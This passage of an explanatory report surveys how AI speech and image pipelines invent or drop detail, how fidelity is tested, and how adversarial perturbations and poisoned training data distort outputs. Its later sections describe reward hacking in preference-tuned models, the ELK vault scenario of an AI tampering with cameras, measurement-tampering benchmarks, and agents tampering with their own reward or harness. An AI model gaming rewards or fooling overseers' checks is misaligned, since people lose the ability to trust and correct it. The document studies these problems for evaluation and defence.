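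Whisper has more opportunities to invent text in longer recordings. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of sixteen transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much". In another, it added that the speaker was very tired. If the first conversation were 5,000 words long, those seven extra words would raise the word error rate by 0.14 percentage points, about as much as leaving out "um" seven times.

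To isolate the problem, researchers now play recognisers audio with no speech in it. The correct transcript is empty, so any text is an invention. The word error rate can't measure this at all, since N is zero. The results for Whisper's large-v3 model vary enormously:

- *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) got text from 40.3% of its clips, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* reports.
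- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, got text from 86.88%.
- *Calm-Whisper* (2025) got text from 99.97% of a collection of city noises.

Each test used the same model, so the differences between the figures must come from the choice of sounds, their length and the settings. These figures can't be used to predict how often Whisper will invent text in an ordinary meeting, where most of the audio is speech. They also include both harmless and harmful text. In the *Calm-Whisper* test, Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the clips as the single word "so", and 8.5% of the inventions were longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words).

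The rate depends heavily on the recogniser's design. On the same city noises, *Calm-Whisper* measured only 13.52% for a model that labels each short slice of audio with a piece of text or a blank, which gives it less scope to continue a sentence on its own. Newer systems still have the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech, found that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files in a set of noise recordings, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The figure was 4.5% for a model that the researchers had trained to recognise when the signal was uncertain.

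Existing models can also be changed to invent less text. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper's internal activity differs detectably when it is about to invent text. By shifting that activity, they cut large-v3's rate of invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Some loss is expected because a recogniser that is readier to output nothing will probably also miss some faint speech. A recogniser that never output a word would get a perfect score on a test of noise alone, so anyone choosing a recogniser needs both the rate of invented text and the rate of missed words, measured on recordings like their own.

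## How to test for invented and missing detail

A test of processed images has to look for missing detail as well as invented detail, because a system can avoid inventing anything by leaving detail out. A camera that blurs everything invents nothing, and neither does a speech recogniser that never outputs a word. The simplest image tests give one score for a whole image and mostly detect large errors, while others can identify a single false lesion.

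### Scores for a whole image

Engineers most often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). They subtract the output from a reference pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them to get the mean squared error (MSE). The score, in decibels, is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² / MSE)

where M is the largest value a pixel can have. A gain of 10 decibels means that the squared error is ten times smaller.

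Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) can rank an image with a false lesion above one without. For example, on a scan of 320 by 320 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, network A might leave a random error of about 0.02 at every pixel and score 34.0 decibels. If A also adds a false lesion 10 pixels wide and 10 high, and 0.2 brighter than the surrounding tissue, its score only falls to 33.6. Network B adds no false detail but leaves random errors of about 0.03, so it scores 30.5, about three decibels below A's image with the lesion.

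The structural similarity index (SSIM) is closer to how people compare pictures. The software slides a small window over both images and computes, at each position,

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + k) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + k))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness in the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much the brightness varies within each, σ₁₂ measures whether it varies in the same places, and c and k are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Testers usually report the average over all positions, which hides small errors. With 7-by-7-pixel windows, the false lesion overlaps 256 of the nearly 100,000 windows. Even if SSIM were zero in all 256, the average would fall by less than 0.003.

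Rocafort, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution*, compared such scores with human judgement. They showed people 723 photographs that AI models had enlarged, each beside its original, and asked whether the content had changed. Then they measured how well each score's ranking of the pictures matched the people's, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. PSNR reached 0.45 and SSIM 0.54. An older score called VIF, which estimates how much of the original's information a viewer could still extract, reached 0.81. Scores that rate a picture without the original did much worse, with all but one below 0.15. The best results, up to 0.84, came from general-purpose vision networks further trained on the human ratings. But the raters were looking for changes that are easy to notice, so a network trained on their ratings might still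 miss a small lesion.

Some scores compare the overall spread of pixel values instead of individual pixels. The hallucination index adds noise to the reference until it is as noisy as the output, then measures how far apart the two distributions of values are. In *DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) found the index useful for comparing two models, but noted that nobody knows what value would be unacceptable and that it treats a false spot in the liver the same as one in the bowel. The distance it relies on can also be misleading. In tests by Kc and colleagues, a network's reconstruction from a third of the MRI samples scored better on that distance than a conventional image made from nearly all of them.

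Xia and colleagues define hallucinations as abnormalities that the AI has added. If the AI replaces a real tumour with normal-looking tissue, they class that as a general error instead. A clinic that adopts their definition needs another test for tumours that the AI removes.

### Phantoms and resolution charts

A phantom is an object of known shape and material that a technician scans in place of a patient. The phantoms used to accredit hospital scanners contain simple shapes such as disks, wires and bar patterns. Camera testers use printed resolution charts in the same way. Both are useful because the tester knows exactly what was in front of the sensor.

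The main measurement is the modulation transfer function, which gives the share of contrast that survives at each level of detail. If fine stripes differ by 100 units of brightness in the object and by 40 in the image, the value for stripes of that width is about 0.4. A second measurement, the noise power spectrum, shows how much of the noise is coarse and how much is fine.

These measurements predict how a patient will look in the image only if the system is linear, meaning that its response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each one. Any scene is a sum of wave patterns, so if a linear system also treats every part of the image alike, a tester who knows its response to each pattern can calculate its response to any scene.

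Learned models are not linear. Suppose a noise-reduction rule keeps any difference in brightness greater than 3 units and flattens anything smaller. Bars with a contrast of 10 units come through intact, so the system gets a perfect score for resolution. A lesion as wide as a bar but only 2 units brighter than the liver around it disappears. Testing with fainter bars would reveal this problem, but a network's response can also depend on what surrounds a feature, and a disk in uniform plastic doesn't look much like a tumour in a liver. Kc and colleagues conclude that phantom measurements do not show how a learned method will hallucinate on patients. Phantoms are still good for finding errors in size, position and overall brightness.

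### Finding a known lesion

Task-based tests measure whether someone can still do a particular job with the output. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, a reader sees two images and has to pick the one that contains a lesion. If the processing erases lesions, the reader's score falls towards 50%, the score expected from guessing, however good the images look. The score also falls if the processing adds convincing lesions to healthy images.

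Radiologists' time is expensive, so testers sometimes replace the reader with a calculation, known as a model observer. The simplest kind subtracts the average image without the lesion from the average image with it, and uses the result as a template. It multiplies each new image by the template, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. Images with the lesion should get higher totals, and the separation is

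d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / s

where m₁ and m₀ are the average totals with and without the lesion, and s is the typical variation in the totals. If the totals follow a bell curve, d′ = 2 corresponds to 92% correct in the forced-choice test, and d′ = 1 to 76%. Other model observers also allow for the texture of the noise and for the limits of human vision.

In a multi-reader study, several radiologists read the same patients' images from each method, so the analyst can separate differences between readers from differences between methods. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which three readers looked for tumours that had spread to the brain in scans of 47 patients. Detection was better with a network that also increased the resolution than with an ordinary learned reconstruction.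 Both methods were learned, so the result doesn't show how either compares with older processing. Such studies have to count false alarms as well as lesions found, because software that made every blood vessel look like a tumour would lead readers to report more tumours.

Task-based tests come closest to the decision standard because they measure what readers can do with an image. But each covers only the tasks its designers chose. A lung nodule test would not reveal the extra loop of bowel that Kc and colleagues found in an enlarged CT image, and hallucinations are too varied for anyone to write a test for each kind in advance.

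### Comparing small patches with sFRC

Kc and colleagues report that FDA authorisations of AI software for reconstructing and processing medical images have grown by about 25% a year since 2018. They designed a test, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), to search for errors that nobody has listed beforehand. It compares the output with a reference from a complete scan, one small patch at a time.

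The software uses the Fourier transform to split each patch into wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Patterns of equal fineness lie on a ring around the centre of the transform. For each ring, the software computes

FRC = Σ a·b̄ / √(Σ|a|² × Σ|b|²)

where a and b are the strengths of the same wave pattern in the output and the reference, and the sums run over the ring. The strengths are complex numbers, which also record where the crests of each wave lie, and the bar marks the complex conjugate. A result of 1 means that the two patches contain the same detail in the same places, and a result near 0 means that their detail is unrelated.

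Suppose a ring has only two patterns, with strengths 3 and 4 in the reference. An output that also has 3 and 4 scores 25/25, or 1. An output with 4 and −3 has just as much fine detail, but it is the wrong detail, so it scores (12 − 12)/25, or 0. An output with 1.5 and 2 scores 12.5/12.5, or 1 again, so Fourier ring correlation can't detect a method that halves the contrast of a whole patch, although PSNR would.

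Microscopists already use this correlation to measure resolution, by comparing two recordings of the same object. Kc and colleagues use it to compare two methods of processing. Coarse patterns usually match even where there is a hallucination, and the finest patterns are mostly noise, so they seldom match at all. Hallucinations show up in between. The test works like this:

1. The software moves a window across the output and the reference, and computes the correlation for each pair of patches, ring by ring.
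2. For each pair, it notes the fineness at which the correlation falls below a set level, which was 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI.
3. On a few practice images, experts mark patches that definitely contain hallucinations. The tester places a limit just above the finest crossing point among them.
4. In new images, the software flags every patch whose correlation drops before that limit.

If the correlation in three confirmed false patches drops at 0.21, 0.28 and 0.31 waves per millimetre, the limit goes just above 0.31. The software then flags a new patch whose correlation drops at 0.29 and passes one whose correlation drops at 0.40.

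Window size matters too. Windows of 96 by 96 pixels or more hid small errors among correct tissue, and windows of 32 by 32 or less produced too many false alarms. Kc and colleagues settled on 64 by 64 for CT enlargement and 48 by 48 for MRI.

For the CT task, they shrank abdominal images fourfold and enlarged them again with SRGAN, a network they had trained on images from six patients. After consulting an FDA medical officer, they marked three kinds of error in five images: plaque-like spots, indentations and distorted small structures. They used these errors to set a limit of 0.35 waves per millimetre and relaxed it to 0.33, or one wave every three millimetres. They then tested 188 images in two versions, one with the same smooth finish as the training images and one with a sharper finish that was not in the training images. The test images and the five used for tuning all came from one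 patient, so the settings may not suit other people.

For the MRI task, they ran Bhadra and colleagues' network, which was trained on adults, on five scans of children with two thirds of the samples missing. They tuned the test on one scan to agree as closely as possible with the null-space map of errors, then applied it to the other four. They also tested PLS-TV, a method with a hand-written prior.

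| Test | Method | PSNR (decibels) | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, smooth images | Simple interpolation | 33.9 | 36.8% |
| CT, smooth images | SRGAN | 36.7 | 3.7% |
| CT, smooth images | SR-WGAN, a more advanced network | 39.9 | 4.2% |
| CT, sharp images | Simple interpolation | 32.9 | 39.0% |
| CT, sharp images | SRGAN | 33.7 | 6.5% |
| CT, sharp images | SR-WGAN | 36.1 | 7.5% |
| MRI, nearly all samples | Standard calculation | 30.5 | 1.0% |
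| MRI, half the samples | Standard calculation | 29.2 | 11.2% |
| MRI, a third of the samples | Standard calculation | 27.7 | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third of the samples | Learned network | 28.2 | 21.9% |
| MRI, a third of the samples | PLS-TV | 28.1 | 21.4% |

The CT percentages are shares of 12,032 patches, so the 6.5% for SRGAN on sharp images represents 787 patches. The MRI percentages are shares of only 196. Kc and colleagues call these figures hallucination rates, but they include a lot of plain blur. Simple interpolation fills in pixels by averaging their neighbours and has no learned prior, yet it had the highest rates for CT. Its blurred images lack the fine detail of the reference, which lowers the correlation just as false detail does. A high rate therefore shows that an image differs from the reference, but not whether a viewer would be misled. Kc and colleagues recommend simpler scores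 for errors that anyone can see.

The rates are more informative for comparing two networks that both produce sharp images. SR-WGAN's PSNR on smooth images was more than three decibels higher than SRGAN's, but SR-WGAN had 502 flagged patches to SRGAN's 451. Kc and colleagues are unsure whether SR-WGAN hallucinated more or only caused more false alarms. In MRI, the learned network's PSNR was 2.4 decibels below that of the nearly complete scan. Kc and colleagues consider this misleadingly close, because the network had 43 flagged patches and the nearly complete scan had 2.

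The test also found kinds of error that nobody had marked during tuning, including removed features and false blood vessels. In one CT image, SRGAN had given a small area of fat the brightness of air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none, because such air can indicate a hole in the bowel.

A flagged patch is only a candidate error. Kc and colleagues reviewed the flagged patches in the four MRI scans with a medical officer and found some anomaly in the great majority of them. They did not count the errors the test missed, but they give examples. The test missed a CT error spread over several patches, though it flagged the error in neighbouring slices. In MRI, both the test and the null-space map missed some distorted folds of the brain. The rates are therefore useful for comparing methods under identical settings, but they do not measure how many false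 findings a radiologist would see.

The choice of limit can also reverse a result. In a separate CT task, Kc and colleagues tested PAIL, a method that rebuilt an image from only 36 X-ray views. With the limit at 0.33 waves per millimetre, the software flagged nothing. At 0.50, with smaller patches, it flagged several areas, and the medical officer confirmed a smoothed bowel wall, false dark bands and missing boundaries between muscles. PAIL seems to have recovered detail spaced about three millimetres apart, but not detail spaced two millimetres apart. Kc and colleagues suggest plotting the share of flagged patches over a range of limits, which would show this kind of difference better than the share at a single limit.

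sFRC requires a reference for every image, so a hospital can use it to choose or check software but not to check today's accelerated scan of a patient.

### Tests that need no reference

Iagaru and colleagues offer two tests based on the feasible set, the plausible scenes that fit a reading. In the first, which uses no neural network, software cuts a coarse satellite image into small patches, searches an archive for sharp patches that fit each one, and displays the two that differ most. If all the matches are essentially the same, any good method should get the patch right. Other coarse patches might fit both forest and farmland. Farmland in the middle of a forest is unlikely, but those pixels alone don't rule it out. Before buying sharpening software, a user can look at the pairs and decide whether the differences matter.

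The second test applies their pasting method to a feature that an expert doubts in a finished image. The expert picks a replacement, such as healthy tissue for a cyst, and the software pastes in only the part of the change that the instrument can't register. If the altered image still looks realistic, the reading doesn't support one version over the other. If it looks wrong, as when the satellite houses only blurred, the feature left a trace in the reading. This method needs a linear forward model, and someone has to judge what looks realistic.

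A cheaper method is to run a generative model many times on one reading and map how much the outputs vary. Doctors could distrust the areas that vary most. This works if the spread is well calibrated, meaning that details that appear in 80% of the outputs are real about 80% of the time.

The two-point sensor shows how calibration fails. If an ideal model returns (9,1) in 80% of runs because of its training data, it will still do so in a place where (9,1) is right only 20% of the time. Rare scenes cause a worse problem. If (9,1) was 99 times as common as (1,9) in the training data, ten runs will all return (9,1) about 90% of the time. The map then shows no variation, so there is no warning when a patient's true scene is (1,9).

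Iagaru and colleagues add that a model may produce images that no real scene would, which distorts the spread further and can make a hallucination look like a confident finding. Xia and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on language models between confabulations, which change arbitrarily from run to run, and systematic errors, which may come from flawed training data and recur in every run. Repeated sampling can reveal confabulations but not systematic errors. Testers have to compare many outputs with references to find out whether the spread is calibrated, so a method that needs no reference in daily use still needs many of them beforehand.

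### Tests that an outsider can run

Journalists, buyers and regulators often can't get the raw reading or the forward model, but they can still run the counterfactual test by changing the scene themselves.

One option is to blur a known feature, as the Reddit user did with the picture of the Moon. A tester could blur a printed line of text until several words would fit, then photograph it. If the photo shows a crisp word, the phone has added detail that was not in the blurred text.

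A tester can also remove an expected feature, by covering one window in a regular row or leaving a digit out of a printed sequence, and check whether the processing puts it back. Adding something unusual, such as a crack in one pane, shows whether the processing erases details that were unlikely given its training data. A phone that passes the blur test by leaving blurred text alone could still smooth away the crack.

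Conditions vary from shot to shot, so it is better to photograph two versions of the scene many times than to rely on one picture. The tester photographs them in random order from a fixed position, and someone who doesn't know which version was in place reads the results. The tester can then calculate the tracking score used earlier for the speed signs. Physical objects are safer than pictures on a monitor, which the software may treat differently from a real scene.

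A hospital can do something similar without a patient who has the right lesion, provided that it can run the manufacturer's reconstruction on stored data. For a linear scanner, the reading of a healthy person x with a lesion d would be

f(x + d) + e = y + f(d)

where y is the reading already on file. The tester calculates what the lesion would add to the samples, adds it, and reconstructs both versions. If the lesion is missing from the second image, or appears in the first, the software has failed. The result applies only to lesions of the kind and size that the tester inserted, and only as far as the calculated f matches the real scanner.

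### What viewers notice

Viewers' ratings are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can reveal little about artefacts. The clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost by Hakim and colleagues, which Iagaru and colleagues quote, reports good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases, despite the new artefacts already mentioned in 84.8% of accelerated sequences. (A sequence is one series of images, and a brain examination normally includes several.) The two figures have different denominators, so they can't be subtracted, and neither gives the share of patients with a new artefact.

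New artefacts appeared in 84.8% of sequences, and quality matched or exceeded the standard scan's in 95.7%. If both figures cover the same sequences, at least 80.5% (84.8 + 95.7 − 100) had a new artefact and still looked as good as the standard scan or better. Existing artefacts also became more pronounced in 27.3% of sequences. The readers could recognise an artefact as new only because they had a standard scan to compare it with.

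Readers have also strongly preferred images from other learned methods. In *Pituitary neuroendocrine tumor*, three readers compared a super-resolution network with conventional interpolation on scans of 29 patients. All three rated the network's images significantly higher for noise, sharpness, artefacts, tumour visibility and acceptability for diagnosis. These ratings may well be justified, but the readers would also have rated a sharp but wrong tumour outline highly if they had no way to know it was wrong.

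*Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* compared conventional and learned reconstructions of the same breast MRI data, so differences in the scan could not explain the results. Readers perceived much better contrast in the learned version, but the measured contrast had hardly changed. The study attributes the perceived improvement to clearer edges and less noise. These changes may help a reader find a lesion sooner and involve no invented detail, but the result shows that readers' impressions are a poor measure of contrast.

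Experts also disagree with one another. *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* reports how three readers rated brain scans from 69 patients, made to look for microbleeds (tiny old haemorrhages). All three preferred the super-resolution images overall to ordinary deep learning reconstructions. One found the super-resolution images significantly less noisy, another found them significantly noisier, and the third saw no difference. Only the third reader saw significantly more artefacts in them.

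People notice changed content when they have the original beside them. In the study by Rocafort and colleagues, at least 12 people judged each pair of photographs, and for most pictures they nearly all agreed on whether the content had changed. One model turned a man on a quad bike into a parakeet. SeeSR, a diffusion model that earlier evaluations had rated highly for quality, preserved content poorly. Rocafort and colleagues attribute this to a step that describes the blurred input in words, because a wrong description steers the model towards the wrong picture. StableSR, an older diffusion model, produced less attractive results but kept more of the original. The researchers chose the pictures to cover every degree of similarity, so the results don't show how often enlarging a photograph changes its content this badly.

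Viewers who see only a model's output can judge whether it is plausible and pleasant, but not whether it matches the original. Their preferences therefore don't measure fidelity. Developers train generative models to produce plausible and pleasant output, and a model's ratings can rise when it invents more detail. To learn whether people can rely on an image, testers have to ask viewers a question about the scene to which the testers already know the answer, such as whether there is a lesion in the left temporal lobe, and include scenes where the answer is no.

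## Attacks and training incentives that distort the reading

Most fidelity tests use untampered recordings and measure how a pipeline handles ordinary noise and missing samples. A pipeline that passes them may still fail when someone tries to mislead it or when its developers train it for a goal other than accuracy.

### Where someone could interfere

| Point of interference | Who could reach it | What they could do |
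|---|---|---|
| The scene | Anyone near the sensor | Play a specially designed noise near a microphone |
| The link from sensor to processor | Someone with access to the device, the network or the stored data | Alter scan data before the software turns it into an image |
| The training data | Anyone who supplies recordings to the developer | Add examples that teach the model to fail in certain situations |
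| The model update | The developer's staff, or someone who breaks into the update system | Replace the model on every device at once |

Interfering with the scene or the data link from the sensor distorts one recording at a time, whereas bad training data or a bad update affects every device that runs the model. Signing the data at the sensor can protect the link, but it can't show that the scene was genuine. Faulty equipment can also cause some of the same damage. Researchers staged all the attacks described below as experiments.

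### Small changes to scan data

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks that reconstruct MRI or CT images. Their software searched for the smallest changes to a scan that would most damage the output. With Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, a change too faint to see produced a false structure that a doctor would find hard to dismiss. With AUTOMAP, they drew a small heart symbol on a brain image, and the symbol faded from the reconstruction as they increased the disturbance. Older methods with hand-written priors were almost unaffected by the same changes.

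The researchers also added card symbols and letters to scans as stand-ins for small tumours. Ell 50, trained only on images of ellipses, lost all the added details. Deep MRI kept them, although its training images contained nothing similar. When the researchers gave five of the networks more samples than in training, three produced worse images, one barely changed and only Deep MRI improved. A radiographer who chose a slower scan as a precaution could therefore get a less accurate image.

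Antun and colleagues were looking for any kind of damage. In February 2026, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to insert a detail of their choice, a short white line in the middle of the image. They attacked two widely used networks, UNet and E2E-VarNet, on a public collection of knee and brain scans. To measure the effect, they compared tampered scans with untouched ones, first as simple images that no network had processed, and then as finished reconstructions:

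| Network | Scans | PSNR before the network (decibels) | PSNR after the network (decibels) | SSIM after the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | Knee, one coil | 55.6 | 34.2 | 0.95 |
| UNet | Knee, several coils | 50.4 | 28.5 | 0.82 |
| UNet | Brain, several coils | 61.7 | 26.0 | 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet | Knee, several coils | 50.7 | 31.7 | 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet | Brain, several coils | 60.1 | 41.7 | 0.98 |

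The two versions looked identical before reconstruction but clearly different afterwards, often well beyond the inserted line. Some reconstructions changed the shape of a knee joint, and some added brain folds that didn't exist. The researchers picked out these false structures themselves and did not count how many a radiologist would have believed, so the study shows that the networks are fragile but not how often an attack would lead to a wrong diagnosis.

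They then tried to detect the tampering by comparing the network's image of each scan with one that an older method made from the same data, hoping tampered scans would show a larger gap. The scores for tampered and untouched scans overlapped almost completely. They did not try a data consistency check. That might work better on UNet, which produces a finished image directly, so a bright false line could contradict the samples.

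Buğday and colleagues did not test any defences. They suggest training networks on attacked examples or using methods with a mathematical guarantee. They chose not to train a detector because attackers have usually found ways around them. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) describes training against worst-case errors in how the scanner collects its samples, but its aim is to cope with unfamiliar scanners, not attackers.

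An intruder who can alter scan data can often alter the finished image too, which is much simpler. Tampering with the data would matter most where someone keeps it as the trusted original and reconstructs the image from it to settle a dispute.

Researchers still disagree about whether older methods are safer than neural networks. Antun and colleagues designed their disturbances to defeat the networks and then tried the same ones on the older methods, which biases the comparison towards the older methods. According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues found that traditional methods have these problems too and that networks are more robust. Buğday and colleagues think most published work still favours the older methods, but they see no consensus.

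### Why average accuracy says little about the worst case

Buğday and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that ordinary noise could easily cause such hallucinations, because a disturbance found by searching is very different from a random one of the same size.

Suppose that one pixel of the output depends on n samples, and that a shift of ε in any one sample moves the pixel by wε, up or down. Random noise pushes some samples one way and some the other, so the effects mostly cancel:

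typical random effect ≈ √n × wε
worst possible effect = n × wε

With 10,000 samples, the worst case is 100 times the typical one. Random noise will therefore hardly ever do what the attacker did, and a network can pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail badly against an attacker. The gap grows with the number of samples, which may be why the researchers found that scans from several coils suffered more than scans from one.

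Harmful disturbances don't have to be rare, though. *The troublesome kernel* proves that hallucinations can occur with a probability above zero, but that probability could be one in ten or one in a billion. Antun and colleagues accepted that large statistical tests might show the artefacts to be infrequent. Such tests would be enough for a hospital only if it were worried about noise and not about an attacker.

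A small change to the two-point sensor shows why a very accurate method can become unstable. Suppose the sensor responds slightly more to the first point, reading 1.01 times the first plus the second. The scene (9,1) then gives 10.09 and (1,9) gives 10.01. A method that recovers both scenes exactly has to change its output by 11.3 when the reading changes by 0.08, a factor of about 141. Anyone who can shift the reading by 0.08 can make the method swap the two points' values. A steadier method might limit the factor to 10, but its answers for the two scenes could then differ by at most 0.8, so at least one would be wrong by more than 5.

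The right choice depends on the noise. If the noise is around 0.001, the sensor can distinguish the scenes, and the steadier method discards useful information. If the noise is around 0.1, the accurate method will swap the points even without an attacker. The tests by Antun and colleagues fit this pattern, since networks that were very stable against one kind of change tended to be very unstable against the other. Deep MRI, for example, preserved the small symbols best but was also among the easiest to disturb.

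### Speech that changes or disappears

Speech enhancement has the same weakness. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) added noise to 100 recordings so that the enhanced version of each would contain a different sentence. They shaped the noise so that the original sound would partly hide it, and they had full access to the enhancement models. At one moderate setting, a network that maps noisy speech directly to clean speech produced the attackers' sentence with a word error rate of 0.20. A diffusion model was much more resistant, with a rate of 0.80.

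Part of that resistance came from the random choices a diffusion model makes on each run. When the researchers fixed those choices in advance and removed the limits on the noise, the attack worked better, and the error rate fell from 0.47 to 0.27. When they kept the noise within the strictest estimate of what listeners can't hear, the attack failed, and the error rate for the direct network rose to 1.37, meaning more errors than words.

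Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026), in *Ouroboros*, altered a tenth of the training examples so that the finished model would clean noisy speech normally but output silence when the speech was already clean. The attack worked on more than 99% of clean test recordings across four models and two speech datasets. PESQ, a standard score for speech quality, changed by only about 2% in either direction because they measured it on noisy speech, as developers normally do.

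The researchers then tried filtering the audio and retraining the models on untampered examples. The best filter cut the attack's success rate to 44% but also lowered speech quality. Retraining left the rate above 98% in three of four cases and at 85% in the fourth. Playing the model a recording from a quiet room would have exposed this attack, because the listener would have heard nothing back. That check wouldn't work for a model that failed only on a rare kind of sound. In another version of the attack, two models replaced clean speech with the phrase "this is a test" 84% and 46% of the time.

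### Training for what viewers like

Training can also make a pipeline's output less accurate, even without an attacker. Some developers now tune image models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score, called the reward. If the reward comes from viewers' preferences or from a program that predicts them, it depends on how the picture looks.

Suppose a sensor records only the sum of two points and reads 10. Suppose also that (9,1) and (1,9) are equally common, but viewers slightly prefer the look of (9,1). A model tuned on viewer preferences will earn the highest reward by always returning (9,1), and it will be wrong half the time. Ordinary training at least gives a model a prior based on how common things are, but preference tuning can replace it with one based on what viewers like.

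*DSPO* (2025) reports that people preferred its tuned super-resolution model to the untuned one about 74% of the time on one set of photographs and about 76% on another. It also describes the results as free of hallucinations, but a preference rate can't establish that.

In *OARS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that tuning a model directly on scores that ignore the original image led to severe reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Adding a fidelity term to the reward didn't always prevent it. In one training setup, PSNR fell from 22.7 to 21.3 decibels, which means about 38% more squared error, while the score from MUSIQ, a program that predicts viewers' ratings, rose from 68.6 to 70.6. In another setup, PSNR fell only to 22.4 decibels and the MUSIQ score rose to 71.4.

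Their reward combines fidelity and quality:

R = F × Q + F^(Q/7) × G

F is fidelity, from 0 to 1. Q is the quality of the input on a scale from 1 to 5, and G is how much the model improved it. The next table compares two outputs for a poor input and two for a good one. For each input, the bolder output gains 0.4 in quality and loses 0.1 in fidelity.

| Input quality | Output | F | G | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
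| 2 | Cautious | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.48 |
| 2 | Bold | 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.57 |
| 4 | Cautious | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.55 |
| 4 | Bold | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.45 |

The bold output wins only when the input is poor. Zhao and colleagues intended this, because a badly degraded picture needs more repair. This suits family snapshots, but it allows the most invention when the reading constrains the output least and viewers are least able to check it.

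*RefReward-SR* (2026) offers a partial remedy with a reward model that takes both the low-resolution image and the output as input. It could penalise a model for replacing a man with a parakeet if the low-resolution image clearly shows a man. It can't penalise an output of (9,1) when the true values are (1,9), because both fit the low-resolution image equally well.

### The camera-guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment with a similar structure, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many possible plans, then carries out a plan whose footage people would approve of. Some of those plans keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good.

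More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool them all, so Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the system whether the footage is genuine. The system must somehow represent the tampering to predict what a tampered camera will show, so it should have the information needed to answer. The difficulty is training it to answer honestly. A "direct translator" reports what the system's own model of the world implies, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers to every question that people can check, so training on those questions may produce either one.

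*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. No training method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a dishonest system is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of the model.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests methods for detecting measurement tampering, which it defines as manipulating several measurements to give the appearance of a good result without achieving it. One of its four text datasets consists of short programs in which a robber may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check for the diamond's shine, hardness and name, and some programs fake all three. A detector trained on simple cases,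 where the measurements are always right, has to distinguish programs with faked measurements from programs where the diamond is still there.

One method looks for signs of tampering in the model's internal activity, using examples where the measurements disagree. It performed best on a set of stories about an AI that has to make a profit, though it was far from perfect. On a fourth task, judging whether a program is correct, no method came close to a detector trained on the true answers. The researchers built the discrepancies by hand and did not train an AI to tamper, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well detection would work against an AI that had learned to.

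In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents in a simple game could tamper with their own reward signal. They picked up a key in 73–92% of rounds and opened the door in only 14–17%, yet earned almost the maximum reward. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that in systems that rewrite their own code, such tampering can carry over from one version to the next.

The analogy with today's image and audio models holds best for training. A sharpening model tuned on viewers' ratings is much like the human simulator, because it is rewarded for any output a viewer would accept. But a zoom model only turns a reading into a picture. It doesn't choose actions, so it can't swap the diamond or cover the lens.

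The vault's system also has information that its owners want, whereas a zoom model often lacks the information its viewers want. If the reading doesn't show whether a window pane is patterned, questioning the model can't reveal the answer. At most, the model could indicate how unsure it is. The exception is a detail, such as a scar, that the reading contains but the model has learned to remove because viewers dislike it. Traces of it may remain in the network's internal activity, where a method like those of Roger and colleagues might find them.

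The analogy is closer when one system both controls the sensor and earns a reward for the pictures. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that steers by camera and laser scanner, with an operator who can't interpret the laser data. Suppose such a drone inspected bridges, chose its own route and earned its reward for clear, reassuring footage. It could learn to avoid filming cracks without altering any pixels. Checking its pictures against the raw data wouldn't reveal the omission, so the inspector would have to mark some known cracks on the bridge and see whether they appeared in the footage.

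## Original records in laboratories, newsrooms and courts

An inspector can check processed footage against the raw record only if someone kept that record. The raw record is the earliest stored form of a sensor's reading, before any irreversible processing. A permitted alteration is a change to a recording that a field's rules allow before others rely on it. Drug laboratories, news agencies and courts had rules about raw records and permitted alterations long before cameras contained neural networks. Laboratories allow heavy processing as long as they keep a record of every step, while news agencies restrict the processing itself. Courts mostly ask whether the method is reliable.

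### What a drug laboratory has to keep

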